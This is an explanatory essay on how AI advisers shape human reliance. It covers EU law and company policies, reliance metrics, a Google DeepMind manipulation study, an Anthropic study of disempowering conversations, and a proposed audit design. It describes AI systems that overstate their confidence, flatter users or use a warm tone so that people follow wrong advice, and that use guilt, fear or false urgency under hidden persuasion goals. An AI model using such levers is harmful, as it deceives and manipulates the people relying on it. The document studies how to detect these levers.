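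Anthropic judges reliance on Claude by whether the person "would endorse on reflection" relying on it in that way. A user who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, in which case relying on Claude is fine. It's different if the user has said they want to improve their own skills. Anthropic also accepts that people can reasonably depend on sources they can't easily check, such as a good doctor or an encyclopedia, but only if the source is reliable and their trust passes the sensitivity test, meaning that it responds to the source's reliability.

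These rules still leave a lot to judgement. Anthropic defines manipulation as influencing people through "illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency", and acknowledges that deciding what qualifies can be ethically complicated. Claude also has some freedom in what it emphasises. If someone's pet has died of a preventable illness, for example, Claude shouldn't claim that nothing could have been done, but it can point out that things are clearer in hindsight.

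The honesty rules cover only Claude's own sincere statements. Anthropic also forbids businesses that build products on Claude from having it give users false information that could deceive them. But if Claude honestly answers 90% and a business's software then changes the figure to 97%, a rule about Claude's honesty would not obviously prevent the deception. Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance* reports that Anthropic's separate usage policy will require qualified human oversight for decisions affecting health, finances, legal rights, livelihoods or essential services. From 12 November 2026, businesses must also tell the people affected that they use AI for these decisions, but that notice alone would not reveal the altered figure.

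OpenAI's equivalent of the constitution is its Model Spec. The February 2025 edition asked models to express uncertainty when it would affect what the user does, and ranked a confident wrong answer below both a hedged wrong answer and no answer. It also told models not to pursue an agenda of their own by steering users, whether through psychological manipulation or selective emphasis.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework deals more with dangerous capabilities than with everyday conduct. In September 2025 the company added a threshold for harmful manipulation. It covers models that people could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and so cause severe, large-scale harm. An ordinary AI adviser could mislead its users about its accuracy and still fall far below this threshold.

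### Two cases under the rules

The first case is the stretched display, which overstates the adviser's confidence but improves the sceptic's decisions. For the second case, suppose a shopping assistant uses a warm tone that makes people more likely to follow its advice, including when it is wrong, and a million people choose a phone contract that costs €5 a month more than the best one. The verdicts below are interpretations, because no court has decided these cases.

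| Rule | Stretched display that helps the sceptic | Warm tone that leads to small losses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Article 5(1)(a) | Probably allowed, unless mistakes could cause serious harm | Probably allowed |
| Article 14 | Hard to reconcile with the duties for high-risk systems, once they apply | Probably doesn't apply |
| EU consumer law | Could forbid it in sales to consumers | Could forbid it if the tone is misleading or aggressive |
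| Anthropic's constitution | Forbids it, unless the user asks for it | Discourages it, but Claude may not notice the effect |

The stretched display gives people a false figure to change their decisions, so it could well be a deceptive technique under Article 5(1)(a). It is less clear that the display impairs the sceptic's ability to make an informed decision, because it brings their belief about the advice closer to the truth. The sceptic also makes fewer mistakes overall, so significant harm is unlikely if the questions are trivia.

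If the questions are medical diagnoses, the answer is less certain. In the strong half, the adviser gets five diagnoses wrong. If the sceptic would have got 75% of those right, following the adviser causes about four new mistakes while preventing about eleven others. One of the four patients could argue that the false figure led to their injury. Article 5(1)(a) refers to harm to "another person" and doesn't mention subtracting the benefits to other people. The Commission's smoking example doesn't settle the question, because there the person who suffers the discomfort also benefits. A narrow reading of the ban would probably favour the provider, but relying on that would be risky.

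Article 14 would be a more direct obstacle if the adviser were classed as high-risk. The provider would have to enable the person overseeing the adviser to interpret its output correctly, which is difficult when a stated 97% means 90%. The provider could explain the formula or publish the adviser's accuracy record, but then the overstatement would no longer help the sceptic.

Anthropic's rule is simpler, because it makes no exception for overstated confidence that leads to better decisions. But its honesty rules do not treat a false statement as dishonest if Claude makes it at the user's request. A sceptic who understands the stretched display could therefore ask for it. Otherwise, Claude could still help by showing the sceptic its accuracy record.

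The shopping assistant costs its users €60 million a year, but only €60 each. The Commission considers how many people a practice harms, but says the effects on individuals must always be material and significant. Article 5(1)(a) therefore probably does not prohibit the assistant, which is also unlikely to count as high-risk under Article 14. EU consumer law does not require significant harm, so it protects people better against small losses. However, the assistant may sound warm without making a false claim, and an authority would still have to show that its tone was misleading or aggressive enough to affect what the average consumer bought.

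Anthropic's constitution discourages flattery and reliance that isn't in the user's interest, however small the loss. But it defines deception and manipulation as attempts to influence people, and a model may have learned a warm tone in training without trying to influence anyone. It could sincerely recommend the wrong contract and have no way of knowing that its tone made people less careful. The EU's ban covers unintended effects, but only when the harm is significant. A learned habit that causes small losses can therefore fall outside both the constitution's definitions and the EU's ban. Detecting it would require comparing how often people follow the assistant when it is right and when it is wrong, with and without the warm tone.

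## Measuring whether reliance follows correctness

To find out whether a warm tone makes people follow bad advice, researchers first have to count what people follow. The simplest measures are two rates:

$$\text{overreliance}=\frac{\text{wrong advice followed}}{\text{all wrong advice}}\qquad\text{underreliance}=\frac{\text{right advice rejected}}{\text{all right advice}}$$

Researchers need to measure both overreliance and underreliance, because anything that makes people ignore an adviser lowers overreliance. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 reported overreliance but only 8 reported underreliance.

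Deciding what counts as following advice is harder. One common method compares a person's final answer with the advice and treats every match as reliance. Suppose each question in the 100-question example has two possible answers, and the person's mistakes are unrelated to the adviser's within each half. Someone who never looks at the advice will still match 60 of its 80 right answers and 5 of its 20 wrong ones. The method would count this as following 75% of the right advice and only 25% of the wrong advice, so the person would wrongly appear to rely on the advice more when it is correct.

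### Answers before and after advice

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues avoid this problem in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023) by having people answer before and after they see the advice. The paper's two ratios exclude questions on which the first answer already matches the advice. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) measures how often people whose first answer is wrong switch to correct advice. Relative self-reliance (RSR) measures how often people whose first answer is right keep it when the advice is wrong.

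$$\text{RAIR}=\frac{\sum_i \text{CAIR}_i}{\sum_i \text{CA}_i}\qquad\text{RSR}=\frac{\sum_i \text{CSR}_i}{\sum_i \text{IA}_i}$$

For each question $i$, $\text{CA}_i$ is 1 if the person's first answer is wrong and the advice is right, and $\text{CAIR}_i$ is 1 if the person also switches to the advice. $\text{IA}_i$ is 1 if the first answer is right and the advice is wrong, and $\text{CSR}_i$ is 1 if the person also keeps their answer. Each is 0 otherwise.

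In the 100-question example, the person starts out wrong and gets right advice on 20 questions, and starts out right and gets wrong advice on 15. Their final score is therefore

$$75+20\,\text{RAIR}-15\,(1-\text{RSR})$$

| What the person follows | Display that leads to this | RAIR | RSR | Right answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | Honest | 0% | 100% | 75 |
| Everything | Fixed | 100% | 0% | 80 |
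| A random half | None | 50% | 50% | 77.5 |
| The strong half | Stretched, or honest after practice | 56% | 75% | 82.5 |

Schemmer and colleagues call 100% on both ratios a theoretical goal. The best policy in the example falls well short of it because the ratios are calculated from outcomes, and a person who sees only the confidence figures can't know which of the adviser's answers in the strong half are wrong. A person can therefore use all the available information perfectly and still have a RAIR of 56%, which may look like a failure.

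The ratios also miss some kinds of influence. If a sycophantic adviser always agreed with the person's first answer, there would be no disagreements to count, however many mistakes it confirmed. Asking for a first answer is also a cognitive forcing function, which can reduce overreliance. Twenty of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review asked people for an answer both before and after the advice, so these studies may underestimate how much people rely on an adviser whose answer they see first.

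Schemmer and colleagues used the ratios to test the effect of explanations. They asked 200 people to judge whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, and showed half the participants which words had most influenced the AI's verdict. The AI was 86% accurate in general, but the researchers chose the reviews so that it was right about only half of them. With explanations, RAIR rose from 30% to 39%, which was on the edge of statistical significance, and RSR fell from 72% to 69%, which could easily have been chance.

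The researchers argue that the explanations did more than make people accept more advice, because a general increase in acceptance would also have significantly reduced RSR. This argument is weak because, with standard errors of about three points, the study could have missed a real fall. They also take the high RSR without explanations as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But those people switched to right advice 30% of the time and to wrong advice 28% of the time, so they seem to have been reluctant to switch whether the advice was right or wrong.

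### Telling good advice from bad

Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell good advice from bad from a general readiness to accept advice. It treats accepting right advice as a hit and accepting wrong advice as a false alarm. Sensitivity, written $d'$, is

$$d'=\Phi^{-1}(H)-\Phi^{-1}(F)$$

Here $H$ is the hit rate and $F$ the false-alarm rate. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0, 75% becomes 0.67 and 25% becomes −0.67. We can imagine that each piece of advice seems more or less convincing, and that the person accepts it if it passes some threshold. Sensitivity is the distance between the average right advice and the average wrong advice on this scale. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) explains that at a sensitivity of zero,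 a person can't tell right advice from wrong. The average of the two converted rates shows how readily the person accepts advice, right or wrong.

Suppose a new explanation raises acceptance of right advice from 60% to 75%, and acceptance of wrong advice from 40% to 55%. Sensitivity rises only from 0.51 to 0.55, while readiness rises from 0 to 0.40. If acceptance of wrong advice had instead fallen to 25%, sensitivity would have risen to 1.35 and readiness would have stayed at 0. A study that reported only how often people accepted right advice would show the same 15-point improvement in both cases.

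Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, applied signal detection to ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on tasks that included diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. They compared ordinary AI advice with a procedure in which a person and the AI answer separately, and a second person, also working without advice, decides when they disagree. This procedure was more accurate than AI advice in all ten datasets, by about 4.5 percentage points overall.

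The table shows how often people sided with the AI when it disagreed with their first answer. The sensitivity and readiness figures are rough because they are based on the studies' average rates.

| Who decided | Sided with right AI | Sided with wrong AI | Sensitivity | Readiness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Schemmer and colleagues, no explanation | 30% | 28% | 0.04 | −0.56 |
| Schemmer and colleagues, with explanation | 39% | 31% | 0.23 | −0.40 |
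| Berger and colleagues, people given advice | 34% | 20% | 0.43 | −0.63 |
| Berger and colleagues, tiebreakers | 71% | 53% | 0.48 | 0.31 |

Berger and colleagues conclude that people given advice are too poor at telling correct advice from incorrect advice and also rely on the AI too little. By these averages, the tiebreakers were hardly better at telling the two apart, but they sided with the AI far more often, which helped because the AI was right in about 21 of every 34 disagreements. The tiebreakers never saw the AI's answer, so no confidence figure or warm tone could have influenced them.

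Signal detection also helps explain mixed results on explanations. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised RAIR compared with feature-only explanations, and lowered RSR compared with no explanation. That looks more like greater readiness to accept advice than better judgement of it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations improved an overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 points in two comparisons. But the explanations affected people's willingness to follow right and wrong advice about equally, and the paper warns against treating the gain as better discrimination. If an adviser is right more often than wrong, people can improve this score just by accepting more advice.

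Sensitivity can also mislead if researchers count every match between the final answer and the advice as acceptance. The person who never looked at the advice matched 75% of the right answers and 25% of the wrong ones, so they would get a $d'$ of 1.35, far above anyone in the table. Sensitivity also has no finite value when someone accepts all or none of the advice, because $\Phi^{-1}$ is then infinite. A common correction adds half a case to the number accepted and one case to the total. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses this correction when measuring how well people tell AI teammates from human ones.

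### Splitting the lost performance

Sensitivity and readiness don't show how many right answers each fault costs. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, calculate this by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who chooses between the person's own answer and the AI's. They define the level of reliance, $\gamma$, as the probability that the person chooses the AI's answer when it differs from their own:

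$$\gamma=\Pr[a=y^{AI}\mid y^{AI}\neq y^{H}]$$

Here $a$ is the final answer, $y^{AI}$ is the AI's answer and $y^H$ is the person's answer without advice. The framework then uses four scores:

- $R$ is the best expected score from choosing case by case with the available information.
- $R_\varnothing$ is the best score from always choosing the same side, either the person or the AI.
- $R^m$ is the best score possible at the person's actual level of reliance.
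- $B$ is the score the person actually gets.

The person's total loss, $R-B$, has two parts. Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too seldom, and discrimination loss comes from following it on the wrong cases:

$$\text{reliance loss}=\frac{R-R^m}{\Delta}\qquad\text{discrimination loss}=\frac{R^m-B}{\Delta}\qquad\Delta=R-R_\varnothing$$

In the 100-question example, $R$ is 82.5. $R_\varnothing$ is 80, the score from always following the adviser, which is better than never following it. The whole benefit of choosing case by case, $\Delta$, is therefore 2.5 answers. The table gives losses in answers, before dividing by $\Delta$. For simplicity, it gives the level of reliance over all 100 questions.

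| What the person follows | Actual score $B$ | Best score at that level $R^m$ | Lost through level of reliance | Lost through poor discrimination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 75 | 75 | 7.5 | 0 |
| Everything | 80 | 80 | 2.5 | 0 |
| A random half | 77.5 | 82.5 | 0 | 5 |
| The strong half | 82.5 | 82.5 | 0 | 0 |

Someone who follows a random half of the advice has the right level of reliance, so a general message to trust the adviser more or less wouldn't help them. They need to know which half to follow. The sceptic who follows nothing has a discrimination loss of zero, because someone who never follows advice can't follow it on the wrong questions. A loss of zero is therefore no evidence that a person can tell good advice from bad.

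Counting only disagreements, as Guo, Wu and colleagues do, slightly changes the split for the random half. The adviser and the person disagree on 15 questions in the strong half and 20 in the weak half, so the ideal level of reliance is 15 out of 35, or 43%, rather than 50%. The level of reliance then accounts for about 0.3 of the five lost answers.

Researchers also have to calculate the losses separately for each person. Suppose half the people in a study follow none of the advice and half follow all of it. Their average score is 77.5 and their average level of reliance is 50%, so as a group they look like people who follow advice at random. But each person loses correct answers only because of their level of reliance. Guo, Wu and colleagues' procedure avoids this problem with averaging by matching the ideal decision-maker to each participant's own level of reliance.

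The split can change what researchers conclude from an experiment. Bansal and colleagues had people answer law school admission test questions with AI advice, and suspected that explanations hadn't improved results because they made people rely on the AI too much. Guo, Wu and colleagues reanalysed the data and agreed that people relied on it too much, but found that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions. They suggest designing explanations to help people recognise when the AI is likely to fail, rather than to adjust their overall trust in it.

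Another reanalysis used data from an experiment in which people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Those who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Answering first may therefore correct how much people rely on the AI without helping them judge when to rely on it.

The results depend on how researchers estimate the best possible score. When every case is different, as with exam questions or hotel reviews, nobody can observe how often the AI is right on a particular case. Guo, Wu and colleagues' main estimates treat the experiment's data as the full truth, which gives the ideal decision-maker the benefit of hindsight. In the 100-question example, hindsight would raise the best score from 82.5 to 95, and the practised person would appear to lose 12.5 answers despite using the figures as well as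 possible. They acknowledge that this method gives an upper bound. They also grouped similar cases to get a lower bound, and say this confirmed their conclusions.

The adviser's information also limits how well a person can discriminate. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) uses a signal detection model to show that a less accurate AI can lead to better decisions if its confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones more clearly. For example, an adviser that got 49 right in one half and 29 in the other would be 78% accurate overall, compared with the original adviser's 80%. But someone who followed it only in its better half would get 86.5 answers right, four more than the best result possible with the original adviser.

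### Whether people had enough to go on

A loss shows that someone could have done better, but not that they reasoned badly. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that researchers can call people's decisions flawed only if a perfectly rational person with the same information could have worked out the best choice. To work this out, participants need to know their options, how researchers will score their choices, and enough about how the advice relates to the truth. Researchers should judge people's strategies rather than their outcomes.

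Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions. In 39 of them, the researchers claimed to have found flaws in people's decisions, but only ten of those 39 gave participants enough information to support such a claim in at least one version of the experiment.

Schemmer and colleagues gave participants two practice reviews with feedback and a general description of the AI, but didn't tell them how accurate it was. Participants could hardly have guessed that an AI with 86% accuracy would be right on only half of the reviews they saw. The researchers called people's reluctance to switch "underreliance". That term fairly describes the outcomes, but we can't tell whether those people were being unreasonable.

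The same is true of the unpractised sceptic. Ignoring an honestly stated 90% means 7.5 fewer correct answers, but someone who has never seen the adviser's record may have good reason to doubt the figure. The best policy also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. In the strong half, switching to the adviser's answer corrects about three mistakes for each one it causes. If a mistake caused by switching is more than three times as bad as one the person would have made anyway, it is best never to switch. Unless researchers tell participants how they weigh these mistakes, the results can't show which participants relied on the adviser too little.

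This standard makes experiments less like ordinary life, where people seldom know how accurate a chatbot is or the exact consequences of a mistake. Researchers who don't meet it can still compare two displays and report which one leads to more right answers, but they can't attribute the difference to a bias.

### Asking people whether they trust the adviser

Questionnaires are cheaper than recording people's decisions, and Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that 89% of publications measuring trust in AI use them. But trust is only a rough guide to reliance. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's trust scores explained about 18% of the variation in how often they followed an AI's advice. People with lower scores were more likely to use the underlying evidence. One participant explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".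 That participant might have stopped checking if a designer had tried to raise their trust score.

Trust scores can also stay about the same while behaviour changes. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, average trust was 4.45 out of 7 without explanations and 4.40 with them, although people given explanations switched to correct advice more often.

The most popular trust questionnaire has seven statements about trust and five about distrust. Some researchers reverse the distrust answers and average all twelve, so someone with strong reasons both to trust and to distrust an adviser gets the same middling score as someone with no opinion. Scharowski and colleagues cite another estimate that more than half of publications change the wording of established questionnaires. Researchers rarely check whether the new version still measures the same thing.

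Asking people about each piece of advice separately isn't necessarily better. In the skin-lesion study, Ventura and colleagues found that participants could barely distinguish between their trust in a prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy. Each participant also saw one of five sets of 15 cases, and the set they saw explained much more of the variation in the results than the introduction they had read. A study with only one set of cases could therefore miss a large influence on how well calibrated people appear.

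### What a perfect score leaves out

Even ideal measurements of behaviour can't show whether an adviser influenced people legitimately. The sceptic with the stretched display and the person who practised with honest figures get identical results on all these measures, and neither loses any answers, so a perfect score doesn't rule out deception. A poor score doesn't prove manipulation either, because the sceptic who hasn't practised gets a poor score even with the honest display.

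A higher average can also hide harm to some people. If half the people in a study are sceptics and half take confidence figures at face value, the stretched display raises the average number of right answers from 78.75 to 81.25, even though it harms the second group. Researchers would notice this only if they reported results separately for people with different levels of initial trust.

To tell the two perfect scores apart, researchers would have to change something and measure again. For example, they could reveal the formula behind the stretched display, as in the disclosure test.

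## Detecting manipulation of reliance in deployed advisers

An auditor can test a deployed adviser by changing one feature for some users and comparing their behavior with that of the other users. For example, the shopping assistant's warm tone makes people follow its advice more often, but ordinary usage logs can't show how much of their reliance comes from the tone. To measure that, the auditor has to remove the tone for some users and keep everything else the same.

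Operators already run experiments like this. Meta's researchers compared versions of a chatbot on live traffic, but they counted hearts rather than mistakes. The audit below is a proposal for applying the same method to the four criteria. Some of its steps have precedents in the experiments described earlier, which used recruited participants rather than users of a deployed adviser. Steps marked "proposal" follow from the criteria rather than from those experiments.

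| What the auditor does | Criterion | Closest precedent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Withholds the lever from random users and compares its effect on right and wrong advice | Tracking accuracy (selectivity) | Li, Yang and colleagues compared honest and overstated confidence |
| Compares the lever's effect before and after the adviser's accuracy changes | Tracking accuracy (sensitivity) | Partial: Jones and colleagues compared models that were always, sometimes and never right |
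| Takes the lever away after some months | Use of biases | Proposal |
| Logs whether people open sources, edit the advice or reject it | Ability to check | Wen and colleagues recorded evaluators' time and tests |
| Tells some users how the lever works | Acceptance once disclosed (disclosure test) | Li, Yang and colleagues told people about miscalibrated confidence |
| Asks people later whether they stand by their decisions | Acceptance once disclosed (approval test) | Proposal |

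The auditor can start with the truth test, which needs no users.

### Taking the lever away

Let $F$ be the share of recommendations that people follow, with $R$ for right recommendations and $W$ for wrong ones. The lever's effects are

$$E_R=F_R^{\text{lever}}-F_R^{\text{withheld}}\qquad E_W=F_W^{\text{lever}}-F_W^{\text{withheld}}$$

Suppose the audit of the shopping assistant gives these made-up results:

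| | Plain tone | Warm tone | Effect of the tone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right recommendations followed | 50% | 65% | +15 points |
| Wrong recommendations followed | 30% | 45% | +15 points |

The warm tone persuades people just as well when the assistant is wrong, so it fails the selectivity test. People's ability to tell good recommendations from bad hardly changes (a $d'$ of 0.52 with the plain tone and 0.51 with the warm one). The warm tone might still save users money on average if the assistant usually chooses better than they do, so the auditor should report both effects as well as the final result.

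The auditor should assign a tone to each person rather than to each message, because a warm reply on Monday could affect how someone treats a plain one on Tuesday. The operator should produce each recommendation before adding the tone, because an instruction to sound warm could change the recommendation itself. A warm tone may also keep people using the assistant longer, and the two groups may then ask about different things. The auditor can avoid this problem by comparing only the first recommendation each person receives.

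Random assignment also deals with coincidental agreement. Some people would have chosen the recommended contract anyway, but this should happen about equally often in both groups, so it largely cancels out when the auditor subtracts one group's agreement rate from the other's.

However, the audit depends on wrong advice, which is scarce. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 35% in the share of wrong recommendations that people follow, at the usual significance level, the auditor needs about 1,400 wrong recommendations in each group. If the assistant is wrong one time in 20, that means about 28,000 recommendations per group, and someone has to find out which of them were wrong. A more accurate assistant would require an even larger sample.

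For the sensitivity test, the auditor can wait for the assistant's accuracy to change in ordinary use. A model update may improve it, or an outdated price list may reduce it. If accuracy falls sharply and the tone still adds 15 points, the tone's effect doesn't depend on how good the advice is. The auditor should keep the plain-tone group throughout, because people might follow less advice for unrelated reasons, such as a news story about bad contracts. Both groups would have read the story, so a change in the difference between them is better evidence about the tone.

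To see whether a technique for changing reliance reduced a bias or only offset it, the auditor can withdraw it from some long-term users and check whether their old mistakes return. If they do, that is a reason to investigate further, but it isn't conclusive.

The auditor should also record a few weeks of behaviour before anyone is given the feature that changes how much they rely on the adviser. These records give a rough measure of each person's starting trust, which the auditor needs to see whether the feature helps some people and harms others.

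### Watching, telling and asking

Suppose the assistant links each recommendation to a table of prices, and people open the table for 25% of plainly worded recommendations but only 10% of warmly worded ones. Both kinds are equally accurate, so accuracy can't explain the difference. People who get the plain recommendations might be checking more than they need to. To rule this out, the auditor can see whether more wrong contracts get through when people check less.

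People may open a source without reading it, or edit a draft only to change the greeting. How often they reject wrong advice after opening the source is more informative than counts of opened sources or edited drafts. If they open the source and follow the wrong advice anyway, the check isn't protecting them. The operator should keep these logs only as long as they are needed for the audit, because someone could also use them to model how to influence the same users.

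The disclosure step needs four groups. Some people get the warm tone and others don't, and half of each learn how the tone works. The notice might tell them that the assistant sounds warm with everyone and that the tone makes people more likely to accept its recommendations. The other half should get a notice about something else, since any notice might make people more careful. A short question afterwards would show how many people understood the notice about the tone.

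Suppose an adviser's tone raises the rate at which people follow its wrong recommendations by 15 percentage points. If the effect falls to 5 points among users who are told about it, it depended largely on people not knowing. If it stays at 15, the auditor still can't conclude that users accept the tone's influence, because they may be unable to resist it. The operator should therefore offer users a clearly worded option to switch to a plain tone, and record how many do.

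Asking people whether an adviser has influenced them is much less reliable than comparing the behaviour of random groups, which doesn't depend on anyone noticing the influence. Carroll and colleagues point out that people may be mistaken about how a system works, and that asking whether it changed them can prompt them to agree that it did.

People can judge a decision better later, once they know more. The auditor could show users the contract they chose beside the best ones available that day and ask whether they would choose it again. Their answers would come closer to the informed endorsement that Tarsney describes than a rating at the end of a chat does. The sample should include people who have stopped using the assistant. It should also include people whose assistant used the plain tone, because many people defend whatever they chose, and the auditor can measure the tone's effect only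 by comparing the groups.

### Counting manipulative language

An auditor who can't experiment on users might search the adviser's messages for manipulation. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested how well this predicts the effects on people. They ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, using Gemini 3 Pro. They measured the model's propensity to manipulate (how often it uses manipulative techniques) separately from its efficacy (how often people change their beliefs or behaviour).

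Participants considered a public policy, a choice between two investment funds or a choice between two food supplements. They gave their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, then spent at least five turns talking with the model, which had a hidden goal of persuading them towards one side. The researchers told one version to use specific manipulative techniques. They gave another the same kind of goal without those instructions, and told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation. A comparison group turned over cards with one-sided arguments instead.

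Participants then gave their opinion again and decided whether to act on it. In the policy experiments, for example, they could agree to sign a petition or give up part of their bonus as a donation. An automated judge, which is a language model that labels text, searched the model's replies in these experiments for eight techniques:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- blaming or maligning another group
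- raising doubts about the people and institutions around the person
- raising doubts about the person's own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

| Public policy experiments | Cards | Hidden goal only | Told to manipulate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replies with at least one technique | Not applicable | 8.8% | 30.3% |
| People who changed sides, of those who started on the other side | 31% | 46% | 49% |
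| People willing to sign the petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| People who gave up some of their bonus | 12% | 15% | 15% |

The model used manipulative techniques more than three times as often when instructed to, but its effects on people were not significantly different. In the health experiments, by contrast, 55% of people changed sides after talking with the model instructed to manipulate, compared with 41% for the other version and 46% for the cards. The researchers didn't count techniques in the finance and health experiments, so they can't show that manipulative language caused the difference.

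In the policy conversations, appeals to fear and guilt correlated with less change in people's beliefs and behaviour, while maligning other groups and raising doubts about people's surroundings correlated with more change in beliefs. Akbulut and colleagues did not correct these correlations for the number of comparisons. The correlations also don't establish causation, since the model may have appealed to guilt mainly with people who were already resisting.

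In 22 of 24 comparisons, people in India responded significantly differently from people in the UK or the US, so the results of an audit in one country may not generalize well to users in another.

The experiments don't show whether people relied on the model appropriately, because the policy questions had no agreed answers and the researchers had invented the funds and supplements. The comparison with cards also combines the effect of the model's techniques with the effect of having a conversation. An audit of a deployed adviser should compare it with a version that gives the same advice without the technique being tested.

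### When the automated judge is wrong

Akbulut and colleagues tested their judge against human labels. It was right on 94.8% of clear examples, which experts had labelled. But it agreed with two human raters on only 57.3% of harder cases, which were replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged.

It isn't clear that the judge was the one making mistakes. When experts looked at a small sample of the hard cases, they agreed only weakly with the judge (0.15, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce) and even less with the lay raters (−0.05). A better language model won't remove the disagreement if people can't agree on what counts as an appeal to guilt.

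When manipulation is rare, even an accurate judge can produce mostly false flags. Suppose a judge catches every manipulative reply but also flags 2% of harmless ones, and one reply in a thousand is manipulative. In 100,000 replies, it would flag 100 manipulative ones and about 2,000 harmless ones, so about 95% of its flags would be false. Human experts should therefore review random samples of both the replies it flags and those it passes. The judge is more dependable for comparing two versions of an adviser, since similar errors affect both, unless the difference between the versions itself causes errors. For instance, if one version is warmer, the judge might mistake its warmth for pressure.

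A more basic problem is that the judge detects only the techniques its designers specified. The eight techniques don't include overstated confidence, flattery or a warm tone, so the judge might flag neither the stretched display nor the shopping assistant. A judge that reads one reply at a time also can't detect that the 97% figure is false without the adviser's record.

### Regret and approval in real conversations

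In Anthropic's study *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They looked for disempowerment, meaning that a conversation leads someone to form false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act in ways that don't fit their values.

Transcripts seldom reveal what a person truly values, so the researchers mostly rated the potential for disempowerment. For example, Claude might confirm a user's belief in a conspiracy, call a user's partner "toxic", or write a complete message for the user to send to that partner. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a more capable one rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. The researchers worked from summaries of groups of conversations, which protected users' privacy.

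Among the severe types, potential for false beliefs was the most common, appearing in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The most frequent cause was sycophantic agreement with what the user already believed, rather than invention. Moderate or severe potential of any type was concentrated in personal matters. It appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but under 1% of those about software development.

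The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief and often acted on it, for example by ending a relationship. In 0.018%, users had taken an action that didn't fit their values. Some had sent messages that Claude had drafted, then came back and said things like "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, because someone who regrets a message has no particular reason to tell the chatbot.

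This doesn't measure manipulation, because in many of the conversations users asked for a verdict or a script and the chatbot supplied it. Sharma and colleagues also had no record of which advice was right and no comparison group without the behaviour, so although their results show where an audit should look first, they can't show whether people relied on Claude more when its advice deserved it.

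The ratings also need some caution. Over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels, so a judge that always answered "mild" would be within one level on every conversation except those the human rated severe.

To see how users felt about such conversations, the researchers used a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, for all three types. Approval was well below average where users seemed to have acted against their values, but still above average where they seemed to have adopted a false belief.

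Asking people later whether they stand by their decisions will catch some harms, such as a message they regret sending, but it will miss false beliefs they still hold. An auditor should therefore give them the relevant facts before asking.

These results give developers no reason to treat a thumbs-up as a sign of safety. But they don't prove that disempowerment causes approval, because only some users rate conversations, each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply.

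Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, the part of RLHF that predicts people's ratings. They wrote 360 prompts likely to produce disempowering replies, had Claude generate 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to select among them. The share of selected replies that were disempowering barely changed as the number of replies to choose from increased. This model had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, so it didn't reward disempowerment as raw approval might, but it also didn't reliably discourage disempowerment.

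### The same accuracy in a different order

People can trust two equally accurate advisers to different degrees depending on when the advisers make their mistakes. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, showed 364 people 14 images each, with labels from a simulated AI. Participants imagined being either military operators looking for security risks or moderators protecting children on social media. In most groups, the AI made one mistake, a serious or minor false alarm about a harmless image, which came first, last or at a random point. Other groups saw no mistake.

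Afterwards, people rated their trust in the AI from 1 to 5. The average rating was 2.72 when a serious mistake came last and 3.35 when a minor one did. One person who had seen the serious mistake first said the AI went from "bad AI tool to surprisingly really good AI tool".

The groups without a mistake had seen a more accurate AI, so a fair test of timing excludes them. When Freel and colleagues excluded them, timing still had a significant effect, but only barely ($p=0.047$). The tendency for late mistakes to matter more when they were serious was no longer significant ($p=0.08$). None of the significant differences they list between individual groups is between a serious mistake at the end and an equally serious one earlier. With about 23 people in each of the 16 groups, real differences would have been hard to detect. They also cite a study of robots in which early severe errors did more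 damage than late ones. Freel and colleagues' experiment is therefore modest evidence that order alone can change trust, and it didn't measure whether people followed the AI's later advice.

Even so, it suggests a lever that an auditor could easily miss. An operator could put the hard cases first, finish with easy ones, and then ask for a rating. The adviser's accuracy would be the same, and every statement it made could be true. To detect this, an auditor should log the following for each piece of advice:

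- its place in the session, and how long ago the user last saw a mistake
- how serious that mistake was, and whether the user could have noticed it
- the version of the model, its internal confidence and the confidence it displayed
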